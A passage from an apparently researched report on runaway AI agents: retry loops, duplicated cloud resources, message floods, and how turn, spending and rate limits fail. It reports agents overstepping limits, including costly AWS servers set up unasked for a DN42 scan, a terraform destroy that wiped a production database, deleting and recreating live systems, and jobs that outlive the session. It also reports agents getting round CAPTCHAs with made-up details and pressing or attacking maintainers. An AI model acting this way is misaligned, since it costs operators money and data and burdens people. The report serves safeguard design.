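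*AgentFaultBench* (Sachin Gupta, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini on a real installation of GitLab, a program for hosting code, with artificial rate limits lasting one or five seconds. The agent had to create an issue and write a report. Although the harness already waited out each limit, the agent fully completed only 21 of 48 runs. This rose to 46 when the harness could retry once automatically, and also when a neutral message invited the agent to take another turn.

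More detailed advice was less successful. In 20 cases from a separate set of matched runs, GPT-4o mini succeeded with the neutral message but failed with a list of unfinished steps and instructions. All 20 involved rate limits, and each time the agent made no further tool calls and blamed the limit. The advice included the sentence "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete", which may have encouraged the agent to stop, although the experiment couldn't isolate the cause. Newer Sol and Claude models completed every recoverable case in later tests with a different mix of faults.

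The LIMBO benchmark included a 429 ("too many requests") reply with a Retry-After time, and its agents had a tool for waiting up to 15 minutes. Li reports that agents duplicated a write in 0.4% of runs with this fault or one of three other plain refusals. This rate doesn't show whether agents flooded the service, because a refused write hasn't taken effect and an agent could repeat the request 50 times without creating a duplicate. The figure also combines all four faults and doesn't show how often agents waited, stopped or tried another route.

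LIMBO suggests that a harness can safely retry after a rate limit. When Li's harness automatically retried only after 429 (rate limit) and 503 (service temporarily unavailable) replies, the share of runs in which every effect happened exactly once changed by at most one percentage point for each of four models. Automatic retries did harm elsewhere in LIMBO because the harness also repeated writes after timeouts and other server errors.

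A harness can also choose its response to a limit based on how long it would have to wait. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes such a policy for the model provider's limits. If the wait is a minute or less, the harness waits and retries within a small budget. If the wait is longer, it switches to another model or account, or stops and tells the user when to try again. If the user's plan has run out, it never retries on that account. These rules would mostly suit tools too, but switching accounts to get around an outside service's limit would defeat the limit's purpose, and the service might reasonably treat it as abuse.

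Some agents look for another route when a website blocks them. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) reports how browser-operating agents behaved on sites built to study bots. Some of the sites used a CAPTCHA, a test intended to keep programs out. When the CAPTCHA blocked Skyvern, the agent sometimes reloaded the page in an apparently endless loop, tried to open an account with made-up details, or kept posting to the site. ChatGPT Agent sometimes moved to other sites in the study and clicked buttons there. Claude's browser agent refused to solve one kind of CAPTCHA in 20 separate attempts.

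Skyvern sometimes sent more requests when a CAPTCHA blocked it than it would have on an ordinary visit. However, a CAPTCHA isn't a rate limit, and these individual observations don't show how often each agent does this.

### Search agents and the Retry-After header

Much of the agent traffic that reaches websites comes from the software that fetches pages for the agents. For *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) built two websites and asked AI search services questions about the sites' pages. From September to November 2026, they recorded how many requests each question produced and deliberately made some pages fail.

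| What the website returned | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server error (500) | 3–8 requests | 1 | 5–7 |
| Access denied or page missing (403 or 404) | 1 request | 1 | 4–14 |
| An endless chain of redirects | 1 redirect followed | 9 | 57–77 |

When the website sent a ten-second Retry-After header, none of the three waited ten seconds and then retried. OpenAI's software retried too early after a 503 reply and didn't retry after a 429. Anthropic's didn't retry after either. This spares the website extra requests, but one brief fault can leave the question unanswered. xAI's sent several requests at the same time, as it did for working pages.

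xAI's software sent a median of six requests per question, while the other two sent one. It also read only about the first half megabyte of a page. For a page of 2 megabytes, a website may therefore send about 12 megabytes so that xAI can use half of one.

These requests would also be hard to block. OpenAI's and Anthropic's software identified itself by name, but xAI's identified itself as an ordinary browser and sent its requests from more than a thousand networks. Of the 100 the researchers checked, only 38 came from hosting companies. A website that blocked the other addresses might also turn away ordinary visitors.

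### How much of the traffic comes from loops?

Agent traffic has grown quickly. Chen and colleagues cite figures from Cloudflare and Fastly, which deliver web pages for many sites. On Cloudflare's network, page fetches prompted by questions to AI assistants grew more than 15-fold over 2025. Fastly found that by mid-2025 such fetches made up about a fifth of the AI bot traffic it observed.

The other four-fifths came from other AI bots, such as crawlers that collect pages for training models. Crawlers can strain a site even when they work as intended, but that strain comes from deliberate collection rather than from agents that fail to stop. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, reports that crawlers tend to request rarely read pages. Its regional servers don't keep copies of those pages, so the requests go through to its main data centres.

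The growth on Cloudflare and the share on Fastly don't show how many fetches came from runaway agents. If a page receives 100 requests in an hour, one agent may have fetched it 100 times, or 100 people may each have asked a question about it. Chen and colleagues could match requests to questions because they wrote the questions and put a different tag in each web address. An ordinary website owner has only the server's log and would need the operator's records to distinguish the two cases.

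Stored copies make loops even harder to see. OpenAI's software reused its copy of a fetched page for about 30 minutes, even for other customers. An agent that requested the page through that software every six seconds would make 300 calls in that time, but the website might receive only one request. This reduces the load on the website, but it also gives the agent old information. With Anthropic's and xAI's software, answers could remain out of date for a day or more.

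Caching matters if the agent is waiting for a page to change. Anthropic's software also cached errors. After the researchers repaired a broken page, the software kept returning the error for as long as they tested it, up to about 11 hours. An agent told to check until the site worked again could run all night at its operator's expense without sending the site another request.

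## What happens when an agent keeps creating and deleting resources?

A cloud server costs money from when an agent creates it until someone deletes it, even if nobody uses it. If a looping agent creates one on every turn, the bill keeps growing after the loop ends. At $2 an hour each, 50 servers left running cost $2,400 a day. An agent that deletes what it creates avoids most of that cost, but repeated deletion causes other damage.

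### Five servers for a hobby network

DN42 (Decentralized Network 42) is a private network where hobbyists practise using the routing technology of large internet providers. Lan Tian (2026), in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, describes how an agent tried to join it on 9 May 2026. Using the name JertLinc3522, the agent asked the administrators to register it so that it could "create an index of the network". It said that its instructions kept it from writing code in the project's repository, and that its operator's AWS key would expire the following week. The administrators told it to read the registration guide and ask its owner for permission.

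Later that day the agent filed a proper registration request. It proposed to scan a whole block of private addresses every hour at 100 gigabits per second, according to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post written with AI assistance. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent set up five large servers for this, with 48 virtual processors each, as well as load balancers to distribute traffic and Lambda functions, which are small programs that AWS runs on demand.

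The plan could not have worked because the block contains about 2<sup>120</sup> addresses. One DN42 member estimated that scanning a single subnet of 2<sup>64</sup> addresses would take on the order of a thousand years at that speed. The scan would also have overwhelmed members' connections, many of which run at 1 gigabit per second or less. DN42 doesn't forbid scans, but Lan Tian says people usually announce them first, let others opt out and keep the rate reasonable.

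The agent had created the servers before anyone agreed to connect it, and it kept reminding the maintainers that they were "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour". By Lan Tian's account, some members reached a silent consensus to waste the agent's tokens and its AWS budget. For example, they had it calculate scanning times and sent it to a page of random words, which it recognised as meaningless. These members therefore intended part of the bill, although the agent had chosen the servers without their help.

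After about 24 hours the operator stopped the agent, writing "the cost too high and much charges on card". In the same message, the operator asked the maintainers to approve the registration and promised a smaller agent with a restricted key. The maintainers hadn't approved it yet, so the servers had probably never reached the network they were meant to scan. About an hour later, an email to DN42's mailing list gave the AWS bill as $6,531.30 and included a request for donations in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The members refused, banned the agent and, according to InfoQ, adopted a rule that only real people can take part.

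The operator later said that the agent had repeatedly deployed the same template, duplicating servers, load balancers and Lambda functions, and that AWS had reduced the bill to $1,894.

The amount, the reduction and the explanation come only from the operator, though InfoQ reports them as fact. Logan Kelly of Waxell, a company that sells controls for agents, points out that outsiders can't check the original messages because they either require a sign-in or are missing from the public archive. Lan Tian's post gives the bill as $6,531.10 in one place. One member suspected a scam on the first day, and the request for cryptocurrency gives the operator a motive to exaggerate.

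The original five servers alone probably don't account for the full $6,531. At an assumed $2 an hour each, they would cost $240 a day. To reach $6,531 through servers alone, the agent would have needed about 27 copies of the set running all day, or some 136 servers with more than 6,500 virtual processors, and AWS limits how much an account can run. Load balancers and outgoing traffic would reduce the number needed. A member who refused to donate mentioned "30 aws servers", which would be six copies costing $1,440 a day. Duplication is therefore a plausible explanation, but the published figures don't show how many copies there were.

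### When a repeated request makes a second copy

The template in the operator's explanation was for CloudFormation, an AWS service that reads a list of resources from a text file and creates them together as a *stack*. A stack's name must be unique within its region (the geographical area where AWS runs it), according to Botocore's *CloudFormation / Client / create_stack*, the documentation for a Python library that controls AWS. Deploying the same template twice therefore doesn't automatically create duplicates. A second request to create a stack with the same name fails with an error that the stack already exists, as a programming book from Packt shows. Changing the stack requires a separate update command.

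If the agent calls its second attempt "scanner-2", however, CloudFormation creates a new stack with another copy of everything in the template. The template can prevent this by giving its resources fixed names, because the second stack fails if a name is already in use. AWS advises users who get this error to choose another name or leave it out, in which case CloudFormation generates a unique one. An agent that follows this advice avoids the error but can then create duplicate resources.

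If the DN42 operator was right about the cause, the agent most likely used a new stack name or region each time.

An agent can also skip templates and create servers directly with the RunInstances command. AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests* describes the safeguard for this, a *client token* that works like an idempotency key. If the caller leaves the token out, AWS uses a random one for that request, so it treats a new tool call as a new request, as with Stripe's automatic keys.

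AWS doesn't treat every pair of identical requests as one, because the caller may want both. According to a passage from Amazon's engineers, saved on the annotation site Hypothesis, two identical requests for a database table within a short time are probably a mistake, but someone who sends two identical requests for a server may well want two servers.

| Second request | What happens |
|---|---|
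| Create a stack with the same name in the same region | AWS refuses it |
| Create a stack with a new name, from a template with fixed resource names | The stack fails if the names are in use |
| Create a stack with a new name, from a template without fixed names | A second copy of everything |
| RunInstances with the same token and the same details | No new server |
| RunInstances with the same token but another region | A second server |
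| RunInstances without a token | A second server |

Another limit of tokens is that if a request names an *availability zone* (one of several separate groups of data centres in a region), the token only prevents duplicates within that zone. Suppose a request for a server in zone A times out, and the agent sensibly tries zone B with the same token. If the first request had worked, the company now has two servers.

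Deleting servers on AWS is safer to repeat than creating them, because the command that creates them isn't protected against repetition by default. AWS lists TerminateInstances, which deletes servers, as idempotent without any token, so an agent that isn't sure whether a server is gone can safely repeat the request.

### How an agent comes to create the same thing again

An agent can create duplicate resources even when no error occurs. AWS typically replies to a request before finishing the work, so a successful reply may only mean that the work has started. An agent that checks for the resource too early may then try to create it again.

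A partial failure can have the same result. Suppose a CloudFormation template contains five servers and a Lambda function, and AWS creates the servers but refuses to create the function because the agent lacks a permission. By default, CloudFormation then deletes the servers. But it also has an option to keep the resources it created successfully, which helps a person find out what went wrong. With that option on, an agent that treats the whole deployment as failed and tries again under a new name leaves five more servers running each time, or 50 after ten attempts.

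Third, an agent can lose track of which resources already exist. Some tools record them in a file, and losing that file is enough to cause this.

*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (Grigorev, 2026) describes such a case. Grigorev, an engineer who runs online courses, was using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to move a website to AWS. The agent used Terraform, which, like CloudFormation, creates resources from a written description. Terraform records the resources it has created in a *state file*. Grigorev had left that file on an old computer, so Terraform planned to create everything from scratch. He cancelled the operation because the long list of new resources looked wrong, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

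### When the clean-up deletes the original

Grigorev asked Claude to identify the new resources and delete only those, and meanwhile fetched the state file from the old computer. Claude unpacked the old file, which replaced the current one. Partway through the clean-up, Claude said it would switch to "terraform destroy", which deletes everything listed in the state file, because this would be cleaner than deleting items one by one. That would have been reasonable with the newer state file, which listed only the duplicates, but the old one covered the live course platform, so the command deleted the platform's database, network and load balancers.

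Grigorev was watching, let the command run and accepts the blame, so this wasn't a runaway agent. Claude had advised him against putting both projects in one setup, though sharing one saved perhaps $5–10 a month. But the case shows why duplicates are harder to remove than to create. A surplus server looks just like the one customers are using, so an agent that has lost the record of which is which must guess what to delete.

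The deletion also removed the automated backups. AWS eventually found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see, and the platform came back online after about 24 hours.

### A night of creating and deleting

An agent can also get into a cycle where it deletes each failed attempt before making the next. Following standard advice can cause this. An answer on AWS re:Post, AWS's community forum, explains that a stack can't be updated if its first creation failed and rolled back, and suggests deleting it and deploying again with the correct permissions. An agent that follows this advice but can't change the permissions will get the same failure every time.

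This hypothetical example is based on how such services work, and its prices and limits are assumptions. An agent must get a test copy of a company's website running. Its template creates a storage bucket for logs, a server and a load balancer, then requests a certificate so that browsers can connect securely. The site fails its final check because a permission is missing, so the agent deletes the stack and starts again. Each cycle takes ten minutes.

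The server costs 10 cents an hour and exists for six minutes per cycle. The load balancer costs 3 cents for each hour or part of an hour. The certificate issuer allows five certificates a week for the same web address.

| | 1 cycle | 5 cycles | 48 cycles (8 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | $0.01 | $0.05 | $0.48 |
| Load balancer | $0.03 | $0.15 | $1.44 |
| Certificates issued | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Buckets left behind | 1 | 5 | 48 |

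The whole night costs $1.92, compared with $1.04 for leaving one copy running. The minimum charge multiplies the load balancer's cost by six, which hardly matters at 3 cents. Five $2 servers with the same minimum charge would cost $480 for the night instead of $80.

The certificates are a bigger problem because the issuer refuses to issue new ones from the sixth cycle on. Even if someone grants the missing permission in the morning, the site can't get a certificate until the issuer's limit resets, and neither can a colleague who needs one for the same address.

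The buckets are left behind because AWS won't delete a bucket until it is empty, and these contain logs. The agent can tell CloudFormation to keep the bucket and delete the rest. The stack's status then changes to "DELETE_COMPLETE", although AWS warns that the user must remove the retained resources by hand to avoid charges. An agent that checks only the status will miss the leftover buckets. If the account is limited to 100 buckets, the loop will reach that limit early on the third night, and nobody else using the account will be able to create one.

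The agent could empty each bucket first, but it would then destroy the logs that might explain why the site keeps failing.

When an agent deletes and recreates a resource, the resource's name or address may change, which can break other people's systems. A service may reserve a deleted resource's name for a while, so an agent that tries to reuse the name gets an "already exists" error for a resource it can't find. The agent can avoid the error by choosing a new name, but any program that uses the old name stops working. A new server may also have a new IP address, which a partner company's firewall will block if it admits only the old one.

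Even one deletion can cause a long outage. *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, published by The Decoder, summarises a Financial Times report on an incident in December 2025. Amazon's coding agent Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, and a customer-facing system was down for 13 hours, according to the report. Amazon blames user error, specifically access controls that gave the engineer broader permissions than expected. It says the outage affected only Cost Explorer, its tool for tracking spending, in one of two regions in mainland China.

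### Storage that fills up

Files accumulate as servers do, though they usually cost less. Shapira and colleagues tested whether someone other than the owner could use up an agent's storage through ordinary requests. A researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to remember all their conversations. Each created a file that grew with every exchange. The researcher then sent more than ten consecutive emails with attachments of about 10 MB each, until the owner confirmed that the mail server had stopped working. The agents never warned the owner about the growing burden.

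The researcher caused this failure on purpose, mainly with email attachments. Ten of them total about 100 MB, only 0.5% of each agent's 20 GB disk, so the mail server must have reached a much smaller limit. An agent could accidentally do the same to other people. If each of the eleven mailings to 1,000 people had carried a 10 MB attachment, every recipient would have received 110 MB.

An agent that wakes every half hour and adds a kilobyte of notes to its memory file would need more than 1,000 years to fill 20 GB of disk space. Copies of large files would fill it much faster. If a coding agent started each repair attempt in a new folder with a new 500 MB copy of the project, it would fill the same space after 40 attempts, which would take less than seven hours at ten minutes each.

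Once the disk is full, other programs on the machine can't save their data either, and a database may stop accepting changes. The agent's next attempt fails for lack of space, however good its repair is. If it deletes files to make room, it has to work out which of the 40 folders contains the only copy of something a person still needs.

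## What happens when an agent keeps sending messages?

An extra message takes up the recipient's time, whereas an extra server costs the account's owner money. The message is sent under the operator's name, the operator can rarely retract it, and any reply may trigger the agent again.

Suppose the agent has posted the same news on ticket 4312 five times, and the customer writes back, "Why do I keep getting these?" Many harnesses start a new run for each incoming message, so the complaint triggers a run in which the agent posts an apology. If the customer replies to the apology, that starts another run. A limit on turns per run doesn't prevent this, because each run is short.

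Some services let people withdraw a message, but an agent can do this only if its software supports it. With a basic setup on Apple's iMessage, OpenClaw can send texts but can't unsend them. According to OpenClaw's setup guide, *iMessage*, unsending requires the owner to switch off System Integrity Protection, one of the Mac's main defences against altered system software. Few people would want to do that just in case their assistant misbehaves, and the recipient may read the message before it is withdrawn.

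### Chris Boyd's 500 messages

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, began trying out OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. At first it emailed him a daily news digest. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed "random contacts", according to The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

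Boyd called the software dangerous rather than buggy, and wrote his own security patches for it. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Bloomberg that it wasn't finished and that he intended it for technically skilled people who understand the risks. Neither explained what had gone wrong, but two features of OpenClaw could cause a similar failure.

One is *pairing*, which controls who may talk to the agent. According to the edition of OpenClaw's *iMessage* guide from about that week, OpenClaw by default ignored a message from an unknown sender and replied with a code, which the owner could then approve. This is reasonable if the agent has its own Apple ID, which the guide describes but doesn't require. But if Boyd connected OpenClaw to his personal account, anyone who texted him, such as a plumber confirming an appointment, could have counted as an unknown sender and received a pairing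 code from his number.

In a similar accident, an OpenClaw agent texted a Boxmining writer's girlfriend on WhatsApp because it was following an old entry in its configuration. Messages like these may not involve the language model, so a limit on the model's turns wouldn't stop them.

Pairing could explain the random contacts, but probably not 500 messages to two people. An echo is a more likely cause. When someone texts their own number, the message can appear in the chat twice, once as sent and once as received. If the agent mistakes the received copy for a new message, it answers itself, and that answer comes back too. OpenClaw's developers have since dealt with this problem. A test in the code change *fix(imessage): dedupe reflected self-chat duplicates* feeds in the text "Do you want to report this issue?" as if someone else had sent it and checks that OpenClaw drops it as a "self-chat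 echo".

At six seconds per reply, an echo would produce 500 messages in 50 minutes. An echo explains the messages to Boyd more easily than those to his wife, unless the couple shared a chat with the agent. Without the agent's log, both explanations are guesses, and it is unclear whether there was a loop at all, since a single script could have sent everything in one call.

### The agent in Fedora's bug tracker

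An agent can take up a lot of people's time with far fewer messages if each one needs a considered answer. Fedora is a version of the Linux operating system, and its contributors record faults in a public bug tracker. On 27 May 2026, Adam Williamson of its quality assurance team wrote to a contributor whose account appeared to be running an AI agent. In the thread, on a mailing list of Fedora, Williamson made four complaints:

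- The account had assigned dozens of bugs to itself, although its holder didn't maintain the affected software and had no power to fix it in Fedora.
- It had closed bugs as soon as someone proposed or accepted a fix in the original project, before the fix had reached Fedora's users.
- It had closed other reports as "not a bug". Some of its comments merely restated the report, and one confidently blamed the computer's firmware and recommended installing a driver, which Williamson considered difficult and potentially harmful.
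- It had submitted incorrect fixes, and had answered objections to one of them until the maintainer was overwhelmed and accepted it.

That last fix was for Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora. The Anaconda team later reversed it, but two related changes had already been released in version 45.5, according to It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc*. The Linux news site LWN reports in *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* that the agent also sent pull requests (proposed code changes) to several other projects, which accepted some of them.

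In the Anaconda exchange, each objection prompted another reply from the agent, until the person objecting gave up. An unpaid human contributor would also have tired of defending a bad fix at length, but an agent can write another justification for a few cents. One of Anaconda's developers wrote that the agent's replies were "a bit weird" but plausible, and that the team had spent quite a lot of time on what looked like an eager newcomer's work.

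The agent began assigning bugs to the account on 12 May, about two weeks before Williamson's email. To clean up, Williamson had to go through the account's activity for the whole year and correct each affected bug by hand. Closing a bug is idempotent, but that didn't help, because the agent moved on to a different bug each time.

Nobody has publicly established who ran the agent, and LWN calls the motive a mystery. The account holder replied the same day that someone had compromised his credentials and that he was not behind the agent. Williamson noticed that the account holder's emails didn't read like his earlier ones, and that the GitHub account he now gave as his official one was an hour old. Williamson saw three possibilities: the statement was true, the account holder had been running the agent himself, or an attacker still controlled his email and was writing the replies. It's FOSS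 reports the hijacking as fact, but the thread doesn't settle whether it happened. Fedora removed the account's group privileges.

It is therefore unclear whether this was a runaway agent. If someone told it to fix whatever bugs it could, it should have passed most of them to the software's maintainers, and it was a runaway because it didn't. But if an attacker was using it to build trust, it may have done what the attacker wanted. The Anaconda developer pointed out that the attack on XZ, a widely used compression tool, began with a helpful new contributor whose early changes were harmless. Williamson found nothing outright malicious in the Fedora account's activity.

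### One agent or many senders?

Maintainers elsewhere also get more machine-written text than they can manage. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (March 2026) that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week, and a less popular one about one a month. Now some projects get hundreds at once.

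Robinson suggested that a report might take a maintainer two to eight hours. At that rate, three reports a week would take 6 to 24 hours, which is already a lot for a volunteer. Two hundred reports would take 400 to 1,600 hours, or 10 to 40 weeks of full-time work.

As with page fetches, these figures don't show how much comes from loops. If a project receives 300 reports in a week, they may come from one agent or from 300 people who each asked an agent to find one flaw.

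| | One agent in a loop | 300 people with an agent each |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to review | 300 | 300 |
| Runaway agents | 1 | 0 |
| Reports left after blocking one sender | 0 | 299 |
| Reports in the first week if each sender may submit one | 1 | 300 |

The maintainer has the same amount to read whether the reports come from one runaway agent or from many agents that each stopped when they should have. In the second case, better stopping rules wouldn't prevent any of the reports.

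Robinson's evidence points mainly to many different people submitting reports. Many of them can't answer follow-up questions about the flaws they report, which suggests that they used AI to find the flaws or had an agent do the whole job. Some may have pasted in text from a chatbot without running an agent. It's also possible that many people each have an agent that sends reports repeatedly, because OpenClaw can run on a schedule. If 20 people each told an agent to look for a flaw every half hour and report it, the agents could send 960 reports a day.

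Giving fewer people a reason to submit works against a crowd. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, estimated that fewer than 5% of the security reports curl received in 2025 were legitimate. He stopped paying for reports, closed submissions for a month, and then reopened them without rewards. That should discourage people who hoped to be paid, but it would not affect an agent stuck in a loop.

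Maintainers can't reject every AI-written report, either. Axios reports that the security company Aisle used an agent to find three flaws in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Stenberg's 5% figure is for 2025, and models have since become much better at finding real flaws. A higher proportion of good reports would make the work more worthwhile, but by Robinson's estimate, 200 genuine reports would still take at least 400 hours.

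### A program that answered itself

Programs that sent messages automatically got into loops long before language models existed. In 1993 Richard Depew wrote ARMM (Automated Retroactive Minimal Moderation) for Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups. ARMM was meant to send control messages that cancelled posts from sites that allowed anonymous posting.

ARMM's test for anonymous posts also matched its own control messages, so each message it sent triggered another. It sent more than 200 messages to a group for Usenet administrators before it stopped. The *ARMM* entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, dates this to the night of 30 March 1993, but an older version of the entry gives 31 March.

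Each ARMM message also added text to the previous message's subject and other headers, until the headers filled several screens. If every message added one line, the 200th would have 200 extra lines, and all 200 messages would have 20,100 in total. ARMM's readers received all of this text, whereas an agent's growing record normally goes only to the model.

No second program was involved, and ARMM did not need to understand anything it read. OpenClaw's self-chat echo is essentially the same mistake.

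### The email rules of 2004

Automatic email replies have caused similar trouble. Suppose two people go on holiday with out-of-office replies switched on, and one emails the other just before leaving. The second person's program replies, the first person's program replies to that, and the exchange could continue until one of them returns.

*Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), also known as RFC 3834, is a proposed internet standard that sets out how to prevent this. Most of its rules are recommendations, which email programs should follow unless they have a good reason not to.

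| Rule | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Mark automatic mail with a header called Auto-Submitted | Lets other programs recognise it |
| Don't automatically answer mail that carries the mark | Ends an exchange between two programs |
| Send the same absence notice to the same sender only once in several days, by default seven | Limits a loop if the marks fail |
| Send each automatic reply to one recipient | Keeps one message from setting off many |
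| Give an address that recipients can use to get a mistake corrected | Lets a person stop the program |

Because the rules overlap, a loop needs more than one failure. If both holidaymakers' programs follow the first two rules, the exchange stops after one automatic reply. If both ignore the marks but keep to the seven-day limit, it stops after each has sent one notice.

The single-recipient rule is meant to prevent a worse kind of loop, in which messages multiply. Moore calls this "sorcerer's apprentice mode". Two out-of-office programs replying to each other keep only one message in motion at a time. But if every message causes two more, there are two after the first round, four after the second and 1,024 after the tenth. For the same reason, Moore advises against sending automatic replies to the address in an email's Reply-To field. A person may have put a whole mailing list there, expecting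 only people to reply.

### Do the rules work for agents?

An agent that sends ordinary email can follow these rules now. If the eleven mailings of the repeated notice had carried the Auto-Submitted mark and the receiving help desks had followed Moore's rules, they would have sent no acknowledgements. They would probably still have opened a ticket for every copy, because the rules cover only replies.

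Moore excludes instant messaging, text messages and Usenet, but many chat services have their own version of the mark. Discord, Slack and Telegram label messages from bot accounts, and OpenClaw uses these labels to detect two bots talking to each other, as its *Bot loop protection* describes. The label depends on the account and not on who wrote the text, so an agent that uses its owner's iMessage account, or a contributor's account at Fedora, has no label. Telegram also doesn't name the bot when a bot posts as a channel, so two bots that do this escape OpenClaw's check.

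The rule against answering marked messages is harder to apply to agents, because people often run several agents that work together. On Discord, Slack and Mattermost, OpenClaw accepts messages from other bots by default, subject to its usual rules about who has to mention whom.

A common compromise is for a bot to answer another bot only when the message mentions it by name. *Discord 安全配置指南*, a Chinese safety guide for teams of OpenClaw bots, recommends this setting after an accident in which somebody addressed everyone in a channel and the bots replied to each other endlessly. One bot can then ask another for help, and the answer triggers a reply from the first bot only if it contains that bot's name. But the bots in the accident had started regularly mentioning each other, and the setting doesn't stop a loop if every answer includes a mention.

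Code-hosting services can use a narrower rule that stops automation from triggering itself. When an automated job on GitHub changes something using the key GitHub supplies for that job, the change normally doesn't start another job. Under GitHub's newer rules, if the job opens a pull request, any further jobs wait until a person approves them. A rule against self-triggering would have stopped ARMM, but it also depends on identity. According to GitHub, a job that uses a personal access token instead can start others. So if an agent runs whenever the code changes and saves its own changes with its owner's token, each change can start it again.

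A seven-day limit is too strict for conversation, since an agent that could answer a colleague only once a week would be useless. OpenClaw instead limits how quickly bots can exchange messages. If two bots exchange more than 20 messages within 60 seconds, it blocks the pair for the next 60 seconds. Slower exchanges can continue, so two bots that together post one message every six seconds could send 14,400 a day. The nine-day relay between Ash and Flux was even slower than that.

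Moore's limit counts the messages one person receives in a week, however slowly they arrive. A closer equivalent for agents would be a rule that an agent may contact a person once and must then wait for an answer. Under that rule, each recipient of the repeated notice would have received one copy instead of eleven, provided the harness kept count. The rule would not have helped the Anaconda maintainer, who answered each time with an objection.

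An agent often can't message just one person in a shared space. A comment on a bug report usually goes to everyone who follows the bug, and all members of a channel can see a message posted there. An agent could reply privately where the service allows it, but reviewers generally want the discussion of a code change on record.

A working contact address can be carried over without that difficulty, and it would help most in cases like Fedora's, where Williamson had only the contributor's own address to write to and couldn't be sure who was reading the mail. Williamson also asked for a clear flag, similar to Moore's mark, on any machine-written explanation or advice that a human expert hadn't carefully reviewed.

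However, operators have less reason to comply than they did with email. Marking an out-of-office notice as automatic has no downside, but an agent that identifies itself may have its work rejected. Axios reports that Scott Shambaugh, who maintains the charting software Matplotlib, rejected an agent's submission because the project wasn't accepting any from AI agents. The agent then reportedly published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of "ego and insecurity", and apologised the next day. An operator could avoid that kind of rejection by leaving the label off, and the maintainers would then have to work out for themselves, as Anaconda's did, whether they were arguing with a person.

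## Which limits stop a runaway agent, and which miss it?

A limit stops a runaway agent only if it counts what the agent is repeating and the agent can't get around the counter. Agent frameworks mostly limit the number of turns, so an agent that does a lot in one turn can stay well under the limit.

### One tool call, 10,000 requests

Suppose a company asks an agent to email 100 customers about a price change. The agent has a command line and a cap of 50 turns. On turn 1 it writes a script to email everyone on the list, but a mistake makes the script repeat the list 100 times. On turn 2 the agent runs the script, which sends the mail provider 100 requests a second, one email each, and finishes after 10,000 emails. On turn 3, with 47 turns still unused, the agent reports that the customers know about the new prices.

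Other common limits would have these effects on the same script:

| Limit | What it counts | Emails sent |
|---|---|---|
| $5 of model use | The model provider's charges | 10,000 |
| No identical tool calls | Calls with the same tool and details | 10,000 |
| Stop after three failures | Tool calls that return an error | 10,000 |
| 30-second timeout that leaves the script running | Time the harness waits | 10,000 |
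| 30-second timeout that kills the script | Time the script runs | 3,000 |
| 200 emails a day, counted at a mail gateway | Emails | 200 |
| Credentials that can't send mail | Nothing | 0 |
| A person approves each command | Tool calls | 0 or 10,000 |

Depth limits in conventional software have the same gap. Bubble, a service for building apps without writing code, by default stops workflows that trigger one another more than 10 levels deep. But one workflow can schedule 1,000 runs that each create a record, and all 1,000 succeed because each run is only one level deep.

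### Turns, money and time

OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, the Agents SDK, limits the number of turns in a run with a setting called "max_turns". OpenAI's *Running agents* defines a turn as one call to the model plus any tool calls in its reply. If a run exceeds the limit, the SDK raises an error and the run ends. The default is 10 turns, according to Tessl, which publishes documentation for software packages.

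One reply can contain several tool calls, so an agent that sends five emails a turn can send 50 in ten turns. The error doesn't reverse any of them. The SDK also lets a programmer replace the error with a message to the user, such as an apology for not finishing in time. Unless that message lists what the agent has already changed, the user may assume it changed nothing.

Other frameworks have similar caps, and Hou and colleagues note that LangChain warns users against disabling one. They also write that a cap can fail when a developer leaves it out, sets it wrongly, or puts it around code that isn't part of the loop.

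A spending cap allows fewer turns per dollar as a run gets longer, because each turn costs more. In an OWASP example quoted by SC Media, a turn costs about $0.001 at the start and $0.50 by turn 100. If the price rises steadily, the first 20 turns cost about $1 in total and the last 20 about $9. A $1 cap would therefore still allow 20 emails if the agent sent one per turn, and a new session would start again at the low price.

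In Forcepoint's September 2026 simulation, a poisoned source led a research agent to make 500 calls when it had no limits and only one call when it had them. The limits were a budget for calls, a cap on how far the agent could follow one topic to another, and a circuit breaker that ends the run if the number of tasks grows too quickly. The reported result doesn't separate the effects of these three limits.

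The 500-to-1 ratio also depends on the ceiling Forcepoint chose for the demonstration. With a ceiling of 5,000, the same agent could have produced a ratio of 5,000 to 1. Forcepoint sells security products and, according to SC Media, had not seen this scenario in real use. The reported figures cover calls and cost, but not whether the limited agent could still answer the research question after one call.

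A timeout sets a time limit, but programmers have to decide what happens when it expires. In the Agents SDK, a tool can have a timeout that raises an error. If the harness only stops waiting, the script may keep sending emails. Even if the harness kills the script after 30 seconds, the script will already have sent 3,000 emails, and the agent may respond to the error by rerunning it from the beginning, which would send another 3,000.

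### Jobs that outlive the session

A limit on the agent's session can't stop a program that no longer depends on that session. Ash, the OpenClaw agent that set up two endless file-checking programs, finished its turn normally and left both running. If a program like that posted one comment a minute, it would post 1,440 a day without adding to the agent's turn count.

Closing the chat window may not stop the agent, either. *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile*, an article on the unofficial OpenClaw site CoClaw, notes that an OpenClaw session can continue after the user's device disconnects.

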